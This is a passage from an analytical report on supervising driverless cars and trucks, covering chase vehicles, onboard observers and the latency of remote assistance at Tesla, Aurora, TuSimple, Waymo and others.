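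A monitor should have been most useful in the five contacts with objects. At 6 mph, a monitor who takes one second to react can stop the car in about 3 meters. But these objects were hard to see from inside the car. One Tesla backed into a wooden pole at 1 mph after reaching a blocked alley, and another caught a rear tire on the corner of a curb while reversing into a parking space. A third scraped its left mirror, on the side farthest from the passenger seat, along a parked tow truck.

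In the other two cases, the object was in front of the car. One Tesla hit a metal chain while turning left into a parking lot, and another clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into a residential street. A monitor had a better chance of preventing the hitch collision, which at 18 mph required reacting about 13 meters away. Stopping for the chain would have been riskier, because a car that stops partway through a left turn may block oncoming traffic.

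A safety driver would have handled the tow truck and the hitch more easily by steering a little to one side. A stop button would have saved the mirrors but left the car stopped beside the obstacle until somebody else got it past.

In the puncture case, the car was already pulling over when its tire hit the curb. Pressing the button earlier might have avoided the curb but left a disabled car in a traffic lane, so pulling over looks right even though it caused a second impact. In the dog case, the Tesla had already slowed and steered left, and the description doesn't include the distance needed to tell whether harder braking would have worked.

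At most five to seven of the 15 crashes gave a monitor a chance to intervene, and all of those were minor. None of the 15 descriptions mentions anyone pressing a stop control. Monitors may have prevented other crashes, which would not appear in the list. To measure how much monitors help, Tesla would have to count every time they stopped a car and simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

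### Aurora's observer

Aurora started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston on April 27, 2025, with Peterbilt trucks built by PACCAR. On some trips an employee rode in the back. Aurora called this person an observer and said they were not supervising the truck at all. According to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, the company expected bad weather on these trips. Its automated driving system, the Aurora Driver, did not yet operate in bad weather and would pull over to the side of the highway. The observer could then switch the truck to manual driving and finish the trip.

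On May 16, less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora's chief executive announced that the observer was moving to the driver's seat. Urmson (2025) wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR had requested the change "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He maintained that the truck did not need a person there to be safe. Aurora had based its safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to run, on nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. It still agreed because PACCAR was a long-time partner.

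Urmson did not identify the parts, and PACCAR declined to comment to Axios. There had been hints of a disagreement before the announcement. In Aurora's launch photographs, the Peterbilt logo had been removed or covered. Two days before Urmson's post, Bleecker Street Research, a short seller that stood to profit if Aurora's shares fell, had suggested that Aurora and PACCAR disagreed about the timing of the launch.

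Headlines described the change as drivers returning to the wheel, which Aurora disputed. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that observers did not operate the truck or intervene in driverless mode, did not help decide when it should pull over, and "could be in any seat". Their job began after the truck stopped on the shoulder, for example because of rain or a tire blowout, which makes them responders in Koopman's scheme. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver's seat for driverless hauls* called them "window dressing".

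The two companies' reasons don't fit together well. If a prototype part fails on the highway, a person in the driver's seat reduces the risk only by taking over, which Aurora said its observer would not do. PACCAR may have assumed that a trained truck driver would grab the wheel in an emergency whatever the job description said, or it may have been concerned about its legal liability or reputation. By October, observers on the new route from Fort Worth to El Paso were riding "far back from the wheel", according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* (2025). Those trucks were also PACCAR's, which makes it less likely that the company mainly wanted someone near the controls.

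Aurora also had a commercial reason to keep the observer's job passive. Federal rules limit how long a truck driver may drive before resting. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which works on roadside inspection, explained in Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) that these limits apply to a safety driver who might have to take over, but not to an observer who does not interact with the vehicle. This exemption helps on a route like Fort Worth to Phoenix, which at about 1,000 miles is too far for one driver to cover legally in a day. However, an exempt observer cannot be counted as protection against a driving error.

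Aurora reported 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026 (*First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter*, 2026) and nearly 440,000 by the end of June, with no collision that it attributed to its system. Only about 6,000 of those miles came before the observer moved to the front. Nearly all the rest must have been driven with an observer aboard, since Aurora had not yet launched the trucks meant to run without one.

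If the observers had no duty to correct the truck, those miles were unsupervised even though the cab was occupied. Tesla's Austin cars in January 2026 may have been supervised from a car behind, with nobody inside. Even without that duty, a professional driver would probably intervene if the truck headed for stopped traffic. Someone judging Aurora's record should therefore ask for a log of every time an observer touched the wheel, the pedals or a stop control in driverless mode. If the log is empty, the miles are good evidence of what the system can do alone.

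Aurora resumed running trucks without an observer in July 2026 by switching to a different truck. It bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, had the engineering firm Roush fit them with its equipment, and closed a new safety case for the truck and hardware before launch, according to Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora launches second generation driverless trucks in U.S. to meet customer demand* (2026). Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) reported on July 22 that the new trucks were starting to run between Dallas and Houston with no one behind the wheel.

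That phrase does not rule out a person in the back. In TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), a spokeswoman said that the trucks needed no human in the cab, but that a roadside assistance specialist might sometimes ride in the back seat on longer routes. July 2026 is therefore the best estimate of when Aurora resumed trips with nobody aboard, about 14 months after the observer took the driver's seat, though some trips since then have had someone aboard. Few trucks were involved at first. A week later, TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) quoted Urmson as saying that the company had 25 trucks operating, of which "a handful" were the new ones.

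PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said on July 28 that the company still had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", as TTNews reported in *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). The exception was on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, where Peterbilt trucks with technology from Kodiak, another developer, already ran with nobody in the cab.

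Kodiak still had what it called a safety observer aboard its trucks on the public highway between Dallas and Houston in September, and planned to remove that person by the end of 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported the company's statement that its trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control. The observer can evidently take over, so the job is much closer to a safety driver's than the one Aurora described.

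## Chase and lead vehicles

When nobody is aboard a driverless vehicle, people can watch it most closely from another vehicle on the same road. A *lead vehicle* drives ahead and reports hazards on the route. A *chase vehicle* follows, sometimes with a radio control that can stop the driverless vehicle. Companies that mention an escort often don't say which of four jobs its crew could do: scouting the route, watching and recording, commanding a stop, or dealing with the vehicle once it has stopped.

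### Four jobs for an escort

Scouting needs the least equipment. A driver and an observer can do it in an ordinary car with a phone or radio, provided the observer knows what the system handles badly, such as a flooded lane or a police officer directing traffic by hand. The observer has to report to someone who can hold the driverless vehicle back or reroute it.

The scout's distance ahead of the truck is a compromise. At 60 mph, a five-mile lead gives five minutes' warning, enough to report a closed lane, decide what to do and direct the truck to an earlier exit. A half-mile lead gives 30 seconds. But the longer the lead, the more the road can change after the scout has passed.

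Suppose a hazard starts at a random time and lasts *L* minutes, and the driverless vehicle encounters it. The chance that a scout *t* minutes ahead also encountered it is (*L* − *t*) / *L*, or zero if *L* is shorter than *t*. The durations below are invented.

| Hazard | Duration | Chance that a scout 5 minutes ahead saw it | Chance that a scout 30 seconds ahead saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight lane closure | 8 hours | 99% | Over 99% |
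| Broken-down car | 30 minutes | 83% | 98% |
| Debris in the lane | 10 minutes | 50% | 95% |
| Car stopped briefly in the lane | 2 minutes | 0 | 75% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 10 seconds | 0 | 0 |

A scout is therefore worth having for roadworks or fog, but does nothing about pedestrians.

A chase vehicle carries a driver and an observer, and follows the driverless vehicle to watch and record it. From behind, the observer can see how the driverless vehicle holds its lane and how nearby drivers react. The chase vehicle needs a camera and a clock that matches the driverless vehicle's logs, so that engineers can line up the two records. A live display of what the software has detected also helps.

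In November 2021, Gatik, which hauls goods over short fixed routes, was running box trucks for Walmart with nobody behind the wheel on a 7.1-mile route in Bentonville, Arkansas. According to Axios' *Driverless trucks are making daily runs for Walmart* (2021), a passenger rode along who could stop the truck in an emergency, and a chase vehicle followed to observe. Splitting supervision this way is sensible because the passenger can see the road that the truck hides from the car behind.

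Gatik planned to keep both for the first few months as part of its validation. Before that, its trucks had completed six months of track and road tests without the safety driver intervening. The company called the new service fully driverless, but Crowe (2021), in *Gatik autonomous box trucks hit new milestone with Walmart*, more accurately wrote that the trucks weren't completely driverless yet.

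A chase crew needs a transmitter to stop the driverless vehicle by radio, and the vehicle needs a receiver that can trigger the brakes even if the driving computer has frozen. One crew member should have no task other than watching the vehicle and pressing the stop button. The vehicle also needs a rule for what to do if it loses the signal. One common design uses a *heartbeat*, a short message that the chase vehicle sends several times a second. If the messages stop arriving, the driverless vehicle stops by itself. Like a stop button in the passenger seat, a radio stop cannot correct a steering error, and the stop can itself be dangerous.

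After a stop, somebody has to protect the vehicle from traffic, talk to the police and get it moving or towed. The crew needs warning lights, cones and towing gear, plus the warning triangles that federal rules require behind a stopped truck. It also needs at least two people, so one can watch traffic while the other works. If the vehicle has manual controls, one crew member should be qualified to drive it.

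The delivery company Nuro described this job in a 2018 guide for Arizona police. Its R1 was a small electric vehicle that carried groceries and had no room for people. Phoenix New Times' *Nuro Tells Police How to Stop Unmanned Vehicles in Arizona* reported that an officer who wanted to stop an R1 was supposed to pull over the chase vehicle, whose crew would then bring both vehicles to the roadside and hand over the documents. The chase vehicles also carried tow hooks. When no chase vehicle was present, police could call a hotline and have Nuro disable the R1 remotely.

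Nuro also promised not to return a stopped R1 to autonomous mode until staff had completed a safety checklist, which included verbal confirmation from the police. A Waymo incident in Chandler, Arizona, suggests why this matters, since a recovery crew needs a way to keep the vehicle stopped before anyone walks up to it. The car had stopped because cones blocked the lane it was turning into. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew* reported that it then drove away from the people who had come to help.

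The driver of a chase or lead vehicle should only drive. A lead driver who is studying a lane closure and phoning in a report is not watching the car in front. The conflict is worse in a chase vehicle, because driving and supervising become urgent at once. If the driverless car brakes hard for no visible reason, the chase driver has to avoid hitting it just as a supervisor has to work out what is wrong. Even on a quiet road the driver has little attention to spare, because a two-second look at a screen uses up a two-second following gap.

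### TuSimple's night run to Phoenix

TuSimple described its escort in unusual detail. On December 22, 2021, about three and a half months before one of its trucks crashed in Tucson, it sent a truck with nobody aboard from a Tucson railyard to a distribution center in the Phoenix area. The truck covered just over 80 miles in an hour and 20 minutes. It drove at night in open traffic, on a route with traffic signals, ramps and highway.

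Heavy Duty Trucking's *TuSimple Completes First Driverless Class 8 Run on Open Roads* (2021) listed three kinds of escort. A survey vehicle drove more than five miles ahead to look for anything unusual. An oversight vehicle trailed the truck and could put it into a minimal risk condition. Police vehicles followed half a mile behind. TuSimple said nobody controlled the truck remotely or intervened.

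Transport Topics' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test* instead places the company's trailing vehicle about half a mile back, ready to intervene, and also reports several unmarked police vehicles.

The difference matters because a vehicle at 60 mph takes 30 seconds to cover half a mile. At that distance, a truck that drifts half a meter sideways appears to move about two minutes of arc, which is close to the limit of normal eyesight in good light. At night the crew would have seen little more than tail lights, if that. If Transport Topics is right, the oversight crew must have relied on video or data from the truck, and being on the same road mainly helped them reach it after a stop. If Heavy Duty Trucking is right, the crew may have been close enough to watch the truck directly.

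In either position, the crew could have dealt with a problem that developed slowly, such as a damaged tire or a truck that kept going toward a closed lane, but not with a sudden swerve. The truck in the April 2022 crash probably reached the barrier about 2 seconds after it began to turn, and a vehicle half a mile behind would have arrived about 28 seconds later. It is unclear from either account whether the oversight crew's command applied the brakes directly or sent the truck's software an instruction to pull over, which would not work if the software had frozen.

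TuSimple described the run as fully autonomous and without human intervention. A supervised run can fit that description, and this one was supervised because the people following the truck could stop it and were responsible for doing so if necessary. The 80 miles are good evidence that the truck managed one route on one night without help. The evidence would be weaker if the survey vehicle had reported a hazard and the company had changed its plans, but neither account covers what the survey crew found.

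### Tesla's chase cars in Austin

Much less is known about the cars that followed Tesla's robotaxis in January 2026. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* described a video of two robotaxis, each followed closely by a black Tesla. Tesla had roughly 50 robotaxis in Austin at the time, according to Tesla North's *Don’t Touch the Wheel* (2026), so the video shows a small part of the fleet. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported that Joe Tegtmeyer, who posted the video, calls the second vehicle a chase car and adds, "I think they're using that for validation."

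On Tesla's earnings call of January 28, six days after the announcement, Musk said the company was giving randomly selected paid rides with no monitor in the car. He added that, as of "maybe yesterday or so", Tesla had stopped using even a chase car, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. This was the first time he confirmed that Tesla had used chase cars.

Tesla did not disclose who rode in the following cars, whether they could stop or steer the robotaxi, what radio link they used or whether they ever intervened. Electrek wrote that the cars "undoubtedly" held safety monitors ready to step in. That is a reasonable guess, but the video cannot confirm it. If the people in the following cars had no way to control the robotaxi, they could only have recorded the ride and helped after a crash.

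It also isn't known how many people were in each car. A reader of Electrek's article pointed out that a lone driver would have had to supervise two cars at once. The reader added that both cars might make the same mistake simultaneously if they were both running Tesla's software in the same traffic. Tesla could have avoided that by having one person steer the chase car and another watch the robotaxi.

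Electrek argued that Tesla had moved its supervision to another car instead of removing it. It said that a system ready to drive alone would not need anyone following it, and that a service with a second car behind every robotaxi could never grow. Tegtmeyer saw the chase cars as a step in validating the system. Electrek accepted that the cars were probably temporary but still considered Musk's announcement misleading.

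Both interpretations can be true. A chase car is a sensible step between a monitor in the passenger seat and nobody at all, because the company can see how riders and other drivers treat a car with empty front seats while someone nearby can still help. But if the people in the chase car could stop the robotaxi, the rides were still supervised. Senator Markey's office similarly said that because Tesla's remote operators can drive a car, it is more important for the company to publish how often they intervene.

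If this was validation, it was also very short. Suppose ten robotaxis had each driven 150 miles a day with a chase car for the five days before January 27. Together they would have covered 7,500 miles, far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles. Tesla must have relied mostly on evidence from earlier driving.

There may also have been few driverless rides left to follow. Electrek reported on the day of the call that an independent analysis had found none of the driverless cars a few days after the launch. Fortune (2026) wrote that the number of such rides was unclear. Musk's statement could be true either because Tesla had stopped following its driverless cars or because it had almost stopped running them.

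Hurd expected the monitors to keep following as long as the software had limits. Months later, Electrek's *Tesla begins ‘engineering tests’ of first production Cybercab in Austin* still described the software as relying on "remote and trailing human support", but gave no new evidence of chase cars. By September, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), a tracking site counted more than 200 Tesla robotaxis in six cities with no safety driver aboard.

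### Bot Auto's caravan

Xiaodi Hou, who founded TuSimple, later started another driverless truck company, Bot Auto. On April 29, 2026, one of its trucks hauled a paid load from Houston to Hutchins, just south of Dallas, with nobody in the cab. FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026) reported that the truck left at 1:16 a.m., drove 231 miles and arrived at 4:57 a.m. Its average speed was therefore about 63 mph.

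Several reports described the truck as if it had traveled alone. According to The Trucker's *Humanless big rig delivers first US freight load*, it ran without a driver, a spotter or remote intervention. In CDLLife's *Autonomous truck completes first fully automated load across Texas*, Hou said there was no observer and that the load ran like any other.

Kaylee Nix, Bot Auto's head of communications, told Cannon in *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem* that "several vehicles in a caravan of sorts" watched the truck's run. She said there was "zero human interaction" with the truck's operation. Company staff also tracked the truck on screens, as ordinary carriers do. If something had gone wrong, Nix said, the truck would have moved off the highway by itself and alerted emergency services and the company's headquarters.

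Nix's statement means that nobody in the caravan affected the truck's driving, but someone may still have been able to. TuSimple also reported a run without intervention, and its oversight crew had a stop command throughout. If Bot Auto's caravan had no such control and no duty to correct the truck, the run was unsupervised even though several people were watching it. Bot Auto could settle the question by saying whether any vehicle in the caravan carried a transmitter.

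Bot Auto's run is more impressive than TuSimple's in some respects. It was almost three times as long, the customer set the schedule, and the company mentioned no survey vehicle or police escort. But Hou's claim that the load ran like any other is hard to accept, since ordinary loads don't travel with several vehicles watching them. The company's figure of less than $2 a mile is also hard to accept, because $460 at most for the trip would hardly pay for the truck and the caravan's crews.

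### Vehicles without a steering wheel

Some driverless vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver cannot test them. The developer can test the same software in an ordinary car, but the results don't fully carry over because the purpose-built vehicle has different brakes, a different weight and sensors in different places. The developer still has to test how the software drives that vehicle on a real road.

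Nuro used chase vehicles to supervise its R1 delivery vehicle. It first tested its software in Toyota Priuses with backup drivers, then put the R1 on the streets of Scottsdale, Arizona, in 2018. Phoenix New Times' *Nuro Beats Waymo?* reported that the R1 was about as large as an all-terrain vehicle and kept to roads with a 25 mph speed limit, in an area of about a square mile. A chase vehicle was to follow it to each delivery and back.

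The police guide called the chase vehicle a "backup control platform", which suggests its crew could do more than watch. Nuro's cofounder, quoted by Digital Trends, said trained operators monitored the R1 and could take control at any time. Nuro also had remote operators, and it is unclear whether the chase crew could steer the R1 or only stop it.

The R1 was easier to supervise from a chase vehicle than most vehicles are. At 25 mph it could stop quickly, and it carried no passengers who could be hurt by an abrupt stop. It was also narrow, so it blocked less of the view of the road for the people in the chase vehicle. These advantages do not apply to a truck on a highway.

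Zoox relied more on analysis. Its robotaxi has no manual controls, and the company tests its software on the road in modified Toyota Highlanders. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes a safety operator in those cars who can take control. Transport Topics reported that the robotaxi first carried passengers on public roads in February 2023, when it took employees along a mile-long route between two company buildings in Foster City, California.

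In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox vice president Qi Hommes explained that the company combines simulations, closed-course tests and road data into a single estimate of risk, which covers hardware, software and the way staff run the fleet. Zoox started with a small fleet and compared the cars' performance with its predictions. By August 2026 it had 3 million miles of driving to check those predictions against.

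Hommes did not mention a chase vehicle to Axios. Zoox may still have used one, but the omission suggests that chase cars contributed little to the company's case. Without them, the first trips depend heavily on the prediction being right, because there are no miles yet to compare it with. A short, fixed route with employees as passengers limits the harm if the prediction is wrong.

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but it has two seats. When Tesla began testing the first production car on Austin's streets, a safety monitor rode in the passenger seat and could see the road ahead, which a chase crew often can't. For a vehicle with seats, starting with a monitor aboard is better than starting with a chase car. When Waymo took the driver out of its vans in October 2017, it also kept an employee aboard, in the back seat, though the vans had ordinary controls (Krisher, 2017).

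Cybercabs began carrying the public in September 2026. Condon (2026) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that regulators doubted the way Tesla had certified the car. At the end of the month, Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that Austin's emergency crews were learning how to handle the car.

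A broken-down Cybercab is harder to move than an ordinary robotaxi. InsideEVs pointed out that when a Waymo car blocks a street, a firefighter or an employee can climb in and drive it away. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it needs a tow or someone who can drive it remotely. A chase vehicle with towing gear could clear it from the lane within minutes, but the company should have another recovery method working before it stops using chase vehicles.

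### How a convoy fails

The worst weakness of a chase vehicle is that the driverless vehicle ahead blocks the chase crew's view. The driverless vehicle hides a width of road equal to *w* × (1 + (*l* + *D*) / *g*), where *w* and *l* are its width and length, *D* is the distance from its front to the hazard, and *g* is the distance from the observer's eyes to its rear.

A robotaxi blocks part of the road ahead from an observer following it. If the robotaxi is 1.9 meters wide and 4.8 meters long, and the observer is 27 meters behind it, or two seconds at 30 mph, the hidden strip is nearly 6 meters wide 50 meters in front of the robotaxi. A pedestrian who walks in from the side there disappears from the observer's view about 2 meters before reaching the robotaxi's path. The observer may glimpse the pedestrian through the robotaxi's windows, but a truck's trailer has no windows. At 65 mph with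 a three-second gap, a trailer hides a strip nearly 8 meters wide, or about two highway lanes, 150 meters ahead of the truck.

If the chase car drops back, the robotaxi hides a narrower strip of the road ahead, but it becomes harder to judge and other cars can cut in. Sending the robotaxi's front camera picture to the chase car works better. The supervisor then depends on a video link, much as a remote supervisor does, but over a shorter distance.

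Traffic lights can separate a chase car from the robotaxi it follows. If the chase car is two seconds behind and the lights run on a 90-second cycle, the robotaxi will get through and leave the chase car at a red about once in every 45 lights. Over a trip with 30 lights, the chance of this happening at least once is about even. While the chase car waits 45 seconds for a green, a robotaxi at 25 mph gets half a kilometer away.

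If a red light separates the chase car from the robotaxi, the chase driver must not run it. The company can have the robotaxi pull over and wait, or let it carry on alone. If it lets the robotaxi carry on, it has accepted some unsupervised driving and should have the evidence to justify that before the trip starts.

Buildings, hills and other vehicles can interrupt a radio link, especially after the two vehicles have separated. If the link uses a heartbeat signal, the designers must choose how long the signal can be missing before the robotaxi begins to stop. At 30 mph, the robotaxi travels only about 7 meters during a half-second limit, but a limit that short may cause needless stops in traffic. A five-second limit avoids most of those stops, but the robotaxi can travel 67 meters while the crew has no working stop button. Whatever the limit, the supervisor needs a light that shows whether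 the link is working, and the crew should test the stop command before every trip.

A crew that worries about losing the robotaxi will tend to follow too closely. Suppose the robotaxi brakes hard from 30 mph, and the chase driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The chase car stops about 7 meters short if it was following two seconds behind, but hits the robotaxi at about 22 mph if it was only one second behind. The supervisor's stop command can cause this crash, so the supervisor should call out when pressing the stop button. The driver should also be free to drop back, even if that means losing sight of the robotaxi.

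Other drivers may also behave differently around a convoy, though there is little hard evidence. The best-documented reaction was to an empty cab. Cheng Lu, then TuSimple's chief executive, watched live video of the December 2021 run and saw a motorist slow down and do a double take on noticing that nobody was driving. In FreightWaves' *TuSimple watch party for driverless Ghost Rider feat left executives speechless*, he said that people had also tried to film the truck. A visible escort could draw even more attention, while drivers who recognize a police car would probably be more careful than usual.

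A chase car also changes what the test can measure. Other drivers often hit test vehicles from behind, as Uber's and Tesla's crash records show, and the chase car takes the place of those drivers. If a robotaxi tends to brake too abruptly, the chase driver knows to leave room. The company may learn of the problem only after it removes the chase car and an ordinary driver is behind the robotaxi.

Engineers can partly make up for this by counting every hard stop and simulating a typical driver following at a typical distance. They can also let the chase vehicle drop out of sight on some trips, while someone at a desk watches the cameras and can still stop the car.

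## Remote supervision and remote driving

Unlike the driver of a chase car, a remote supervisor can't get separated from the vehicle at a red light, and one office can serve a whole fleet. But everything the supervisor sees and does has to cross a data link, usually over a mobile phone network. The link adds delay and sometimes fails.

### Driving, watching and answering

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 50 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 mph. A remote driver is already in control, so they can start reacting as soon as the pedestrian appears on the screen. If the link adds 0.3 seconds in total and the driver takes one second to react, hard braking starts after 1.3 seconds and the car stops about 20 meters short of the pedestrian.

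A remote supervisor also has to judge whether the automated driving system will brake by itself. A supervisor inside the car had 1.3 seconds to notice that the system would not brake and to respond. Delay over the remote link cuts that to 1 second.

A remote assistant can't help with this hazard, because software that has failed to detect a pedestrian won't request help. Even when a vehicle does request help, a quick answer isn't guaranteed. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that a truck should stay safe if nobody responds, because it would carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its own letter to the senator that it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 30 mph covers 40 meters in three seconds.

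Only a remote driver or a remote supervisor can therefore stand in for a safety driver. In a crash in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant helped only after the collision. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The assistant, who was in Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey described anyone with a duty to watch a car continuously and step in unasked, although some of their wording suggests such a role. Zoox wrote that its remote staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Nuro said its remote assistants "supervise" vehicles but described them as giving limited, structured input.

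Tesla told the senator that its remote operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. If that is accurate, they are remote assistants who occasionally become remote drivers, and nobody supervises the cars remotely between requests.

Cost is one reason to wait for requests. If a car has five cameras and each needs 4 megabits per second for a usable picture, watching it continuously uses about 9 gigabytes of mobile data an hour. It also means paying someone to stay alert throughout. The vigilance decrement affects that person at least as much as it affects a safety driver, who can feel the car move and would be hurt in a crash.

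### The delay chain

Latency is the sum of several smaller delays. The table uses plausible but invented delays for a remote driver braking for a hazard, and shows how far the car travels during each one.

| Step | What happens | Delay | At 10 mph | At 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The sensor captures a picture and passes it on | 30 ms | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Encoding | A computer compresses the video | 30 ms | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
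| Uplink | The video crosses the mobile network and the internet | 80 ms | 0.4 m | 1.4 m |
| Display | The desk's computer stores, unpacks and shows the picture | 60 ms | 0.3 m | 1.1 m |
| Human reaction | The person sees the hazard, decides and presses the pedal | 1,000 ms | 4.5 m | 17.9 m |
| Downlink | The command returns to the car | 50 ms | 0.2 m | 0.9 m |
| Actuator | The car checks the command and starts to move the brakes | 50 ms | 0.2 m | 0.9 m |

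Excluding human reaction time, the delays add up to 300 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.3 meters at 10 mph and 5.4 meters at 40 mph. When reaction time is included, the car travels 5.8 meters at 10 mph and 23.2 meters at 40 mph before it begins to slow.

A company that advertises a low latency may be counting only some of these steps. Engineers often quote "glass-to-glass" latency, which runs from the camera lens to the screen and covers the first four rows. A network operator may quote only the uplink. Latency figures are comparable only if they cover the same steps.

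The person's reaction takes the most time, but a safety driver has to react too. Remote driving adds the other steps, and their delay matters more for steering than for braking because a driver steers by making constant small corrections based on where the car appears to be.

A simple model shows the effect. Let *y* be the car's distance from the center of its lane, and suppose the driver steers back toward the center at a speed proportional to the error they saw *T* seconds ago:

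*dy/dt* = −*k* × *y*(*t* − *T*)

Here *k* is how strongly the driver corrects and *T* is the total delay. The car returns to the center without overshooting only if *k* × *T* is at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37. If *k* × *T* is above π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last. If an ordinary driver's delay while steering is 0.3 seconds, a link that adds another 0.3 seconds doubles *T*, so the remote driver can correct only half as strongly without overshooting. A real car is harder to control than this, because turning the wheel changes its direction first and its position afterward.

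Senator Markey's office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. The office relied on *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), an experiment in which Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive through different scenarios in a simulator with varying delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make them drive worse, and they lost confidence in remote driving during the study.

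"Dangerous" slightly overstates this result, since a simulator study with 28 people cannot give a crash rate. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a remote driver performs as well as someone in the car. A company should measure how well its own remote drivers perform over its own link, on a closed course, before relying on them in traffic.

### Uneven delay and missing pictures

An average can hide the delays that matter most. Suppose two video links both average 200 milliseconds of delay. The first always takes 200, while the second takes 150 for 95 percent of the time and 1,150 for the rest. At 30 mph, a car on the first link is always 2.7 meters ahead of where the remote driver sees it. On the second link it is usually 2 meters ahead, but 5 percent of the time it is more than 15 meters ahead, enough for the driver to miss a car braking in front.

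A remote driver can learn to allow for a steady delay by steering early, but not for one that keeps changing. The desk's software can even out the delay by holding each video frame briefly before showing it, but this makes every frame as late as the slower ones.

In the simulator experiment, however, variable delay did not consistently make people drive worse, so the evidence that variability itself is harmful is weaker than the evidence that long delay is. Occasional long gaps are still a hazard because the car keeps moving during them.

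Lost video is harder to notice than late video. To save data, a typical video stream sends a complete picture only occasionally and otherwise sends just the parts that changed. A lost packet can therefore smear or freeze the image until the next complete picture arrives. A frozen picture of an empty street looks the same as a live one, so the remote operator's desk needs to show a clear warning whenever the picture is more than a fraction of a second old.

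When the network slows down, the software may also reduce the picture's detail to keep the video moving. On a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 120-degree view, a pedestrian 50 meters away is about 9 pixels wide. Halving the resolution reduces that to 4 or 5. A chain or a thin post could disappear completely, even though the measured latency would look normal.

### The latencies that companies reported

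Senator Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. The table lists the one-way figures that the senator's office published.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to desk, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
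| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the United States, 250 ms from abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

The office concluded that each company was setting its own threshold for safety, since no federal standard exists. It acknowledged that no research has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The companies' latency figures are hard to rank because some are medians, others are ranges or estimates, and the companies may be timing different parts of the process.

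Waymo compared the delay on its connection to the blink of an eye, which is fair for a one-way trip. A remote driver would need a round trip, with the picture arriving and the command returning to the car. At the published rates, that takes about 300 milliseconds from an American center and 500 from the Philippines, so someone in the Philippines would struggle to drive a car well at city speeds. Waymo does not ask workers there to drive, and another 200 milliseconds makes little difference when a question takes seconds to answer.

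The office and Waymo also disagreed about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argued that the route through the network matters far more, and pointed out that its two American centers have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replied that Waymo's overseas latency was two-thirds higher.

Both are partly right. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, which is easy to miss. The 12,000 kilometers or so between the American Southwest and the Philippines add at least 60 milliseconds, more than half of the gap Waymo reported.

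Tesla's missing figure matters most because Tesla was the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff drove cars on public roads. It also skipped the senator's question about crashes in which remote staff played a part, whereas Motional said its remote staff had not contributed to any crash or near miss. When Tesla replied on March 26, 2026, two of its cars had already crashed in Austin with a remote operator driving, and the company was still withholding what had happened from its public crash reports.

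The companies gave different reasons for refusing to disclose how often remote staff step in. May Mobility said the rate was changing quickly and that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is not material, since its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Instead of a rate, Motional gave the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent by 2026. That suggests its software got better at handling these obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

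Waymo has a point about raw requests, but that is a reason to publish better numbers. A useful disclosure would include how many answers per thousand miles changed what a car did, and how many of those answers were wrong. Waymo says it logs and audits every interaction, so it should be able to work out both.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The companies assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office countered with a school-bus case in Austin on January 12, 2026, which shows why the assurance is weaker than it sounds. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the case.

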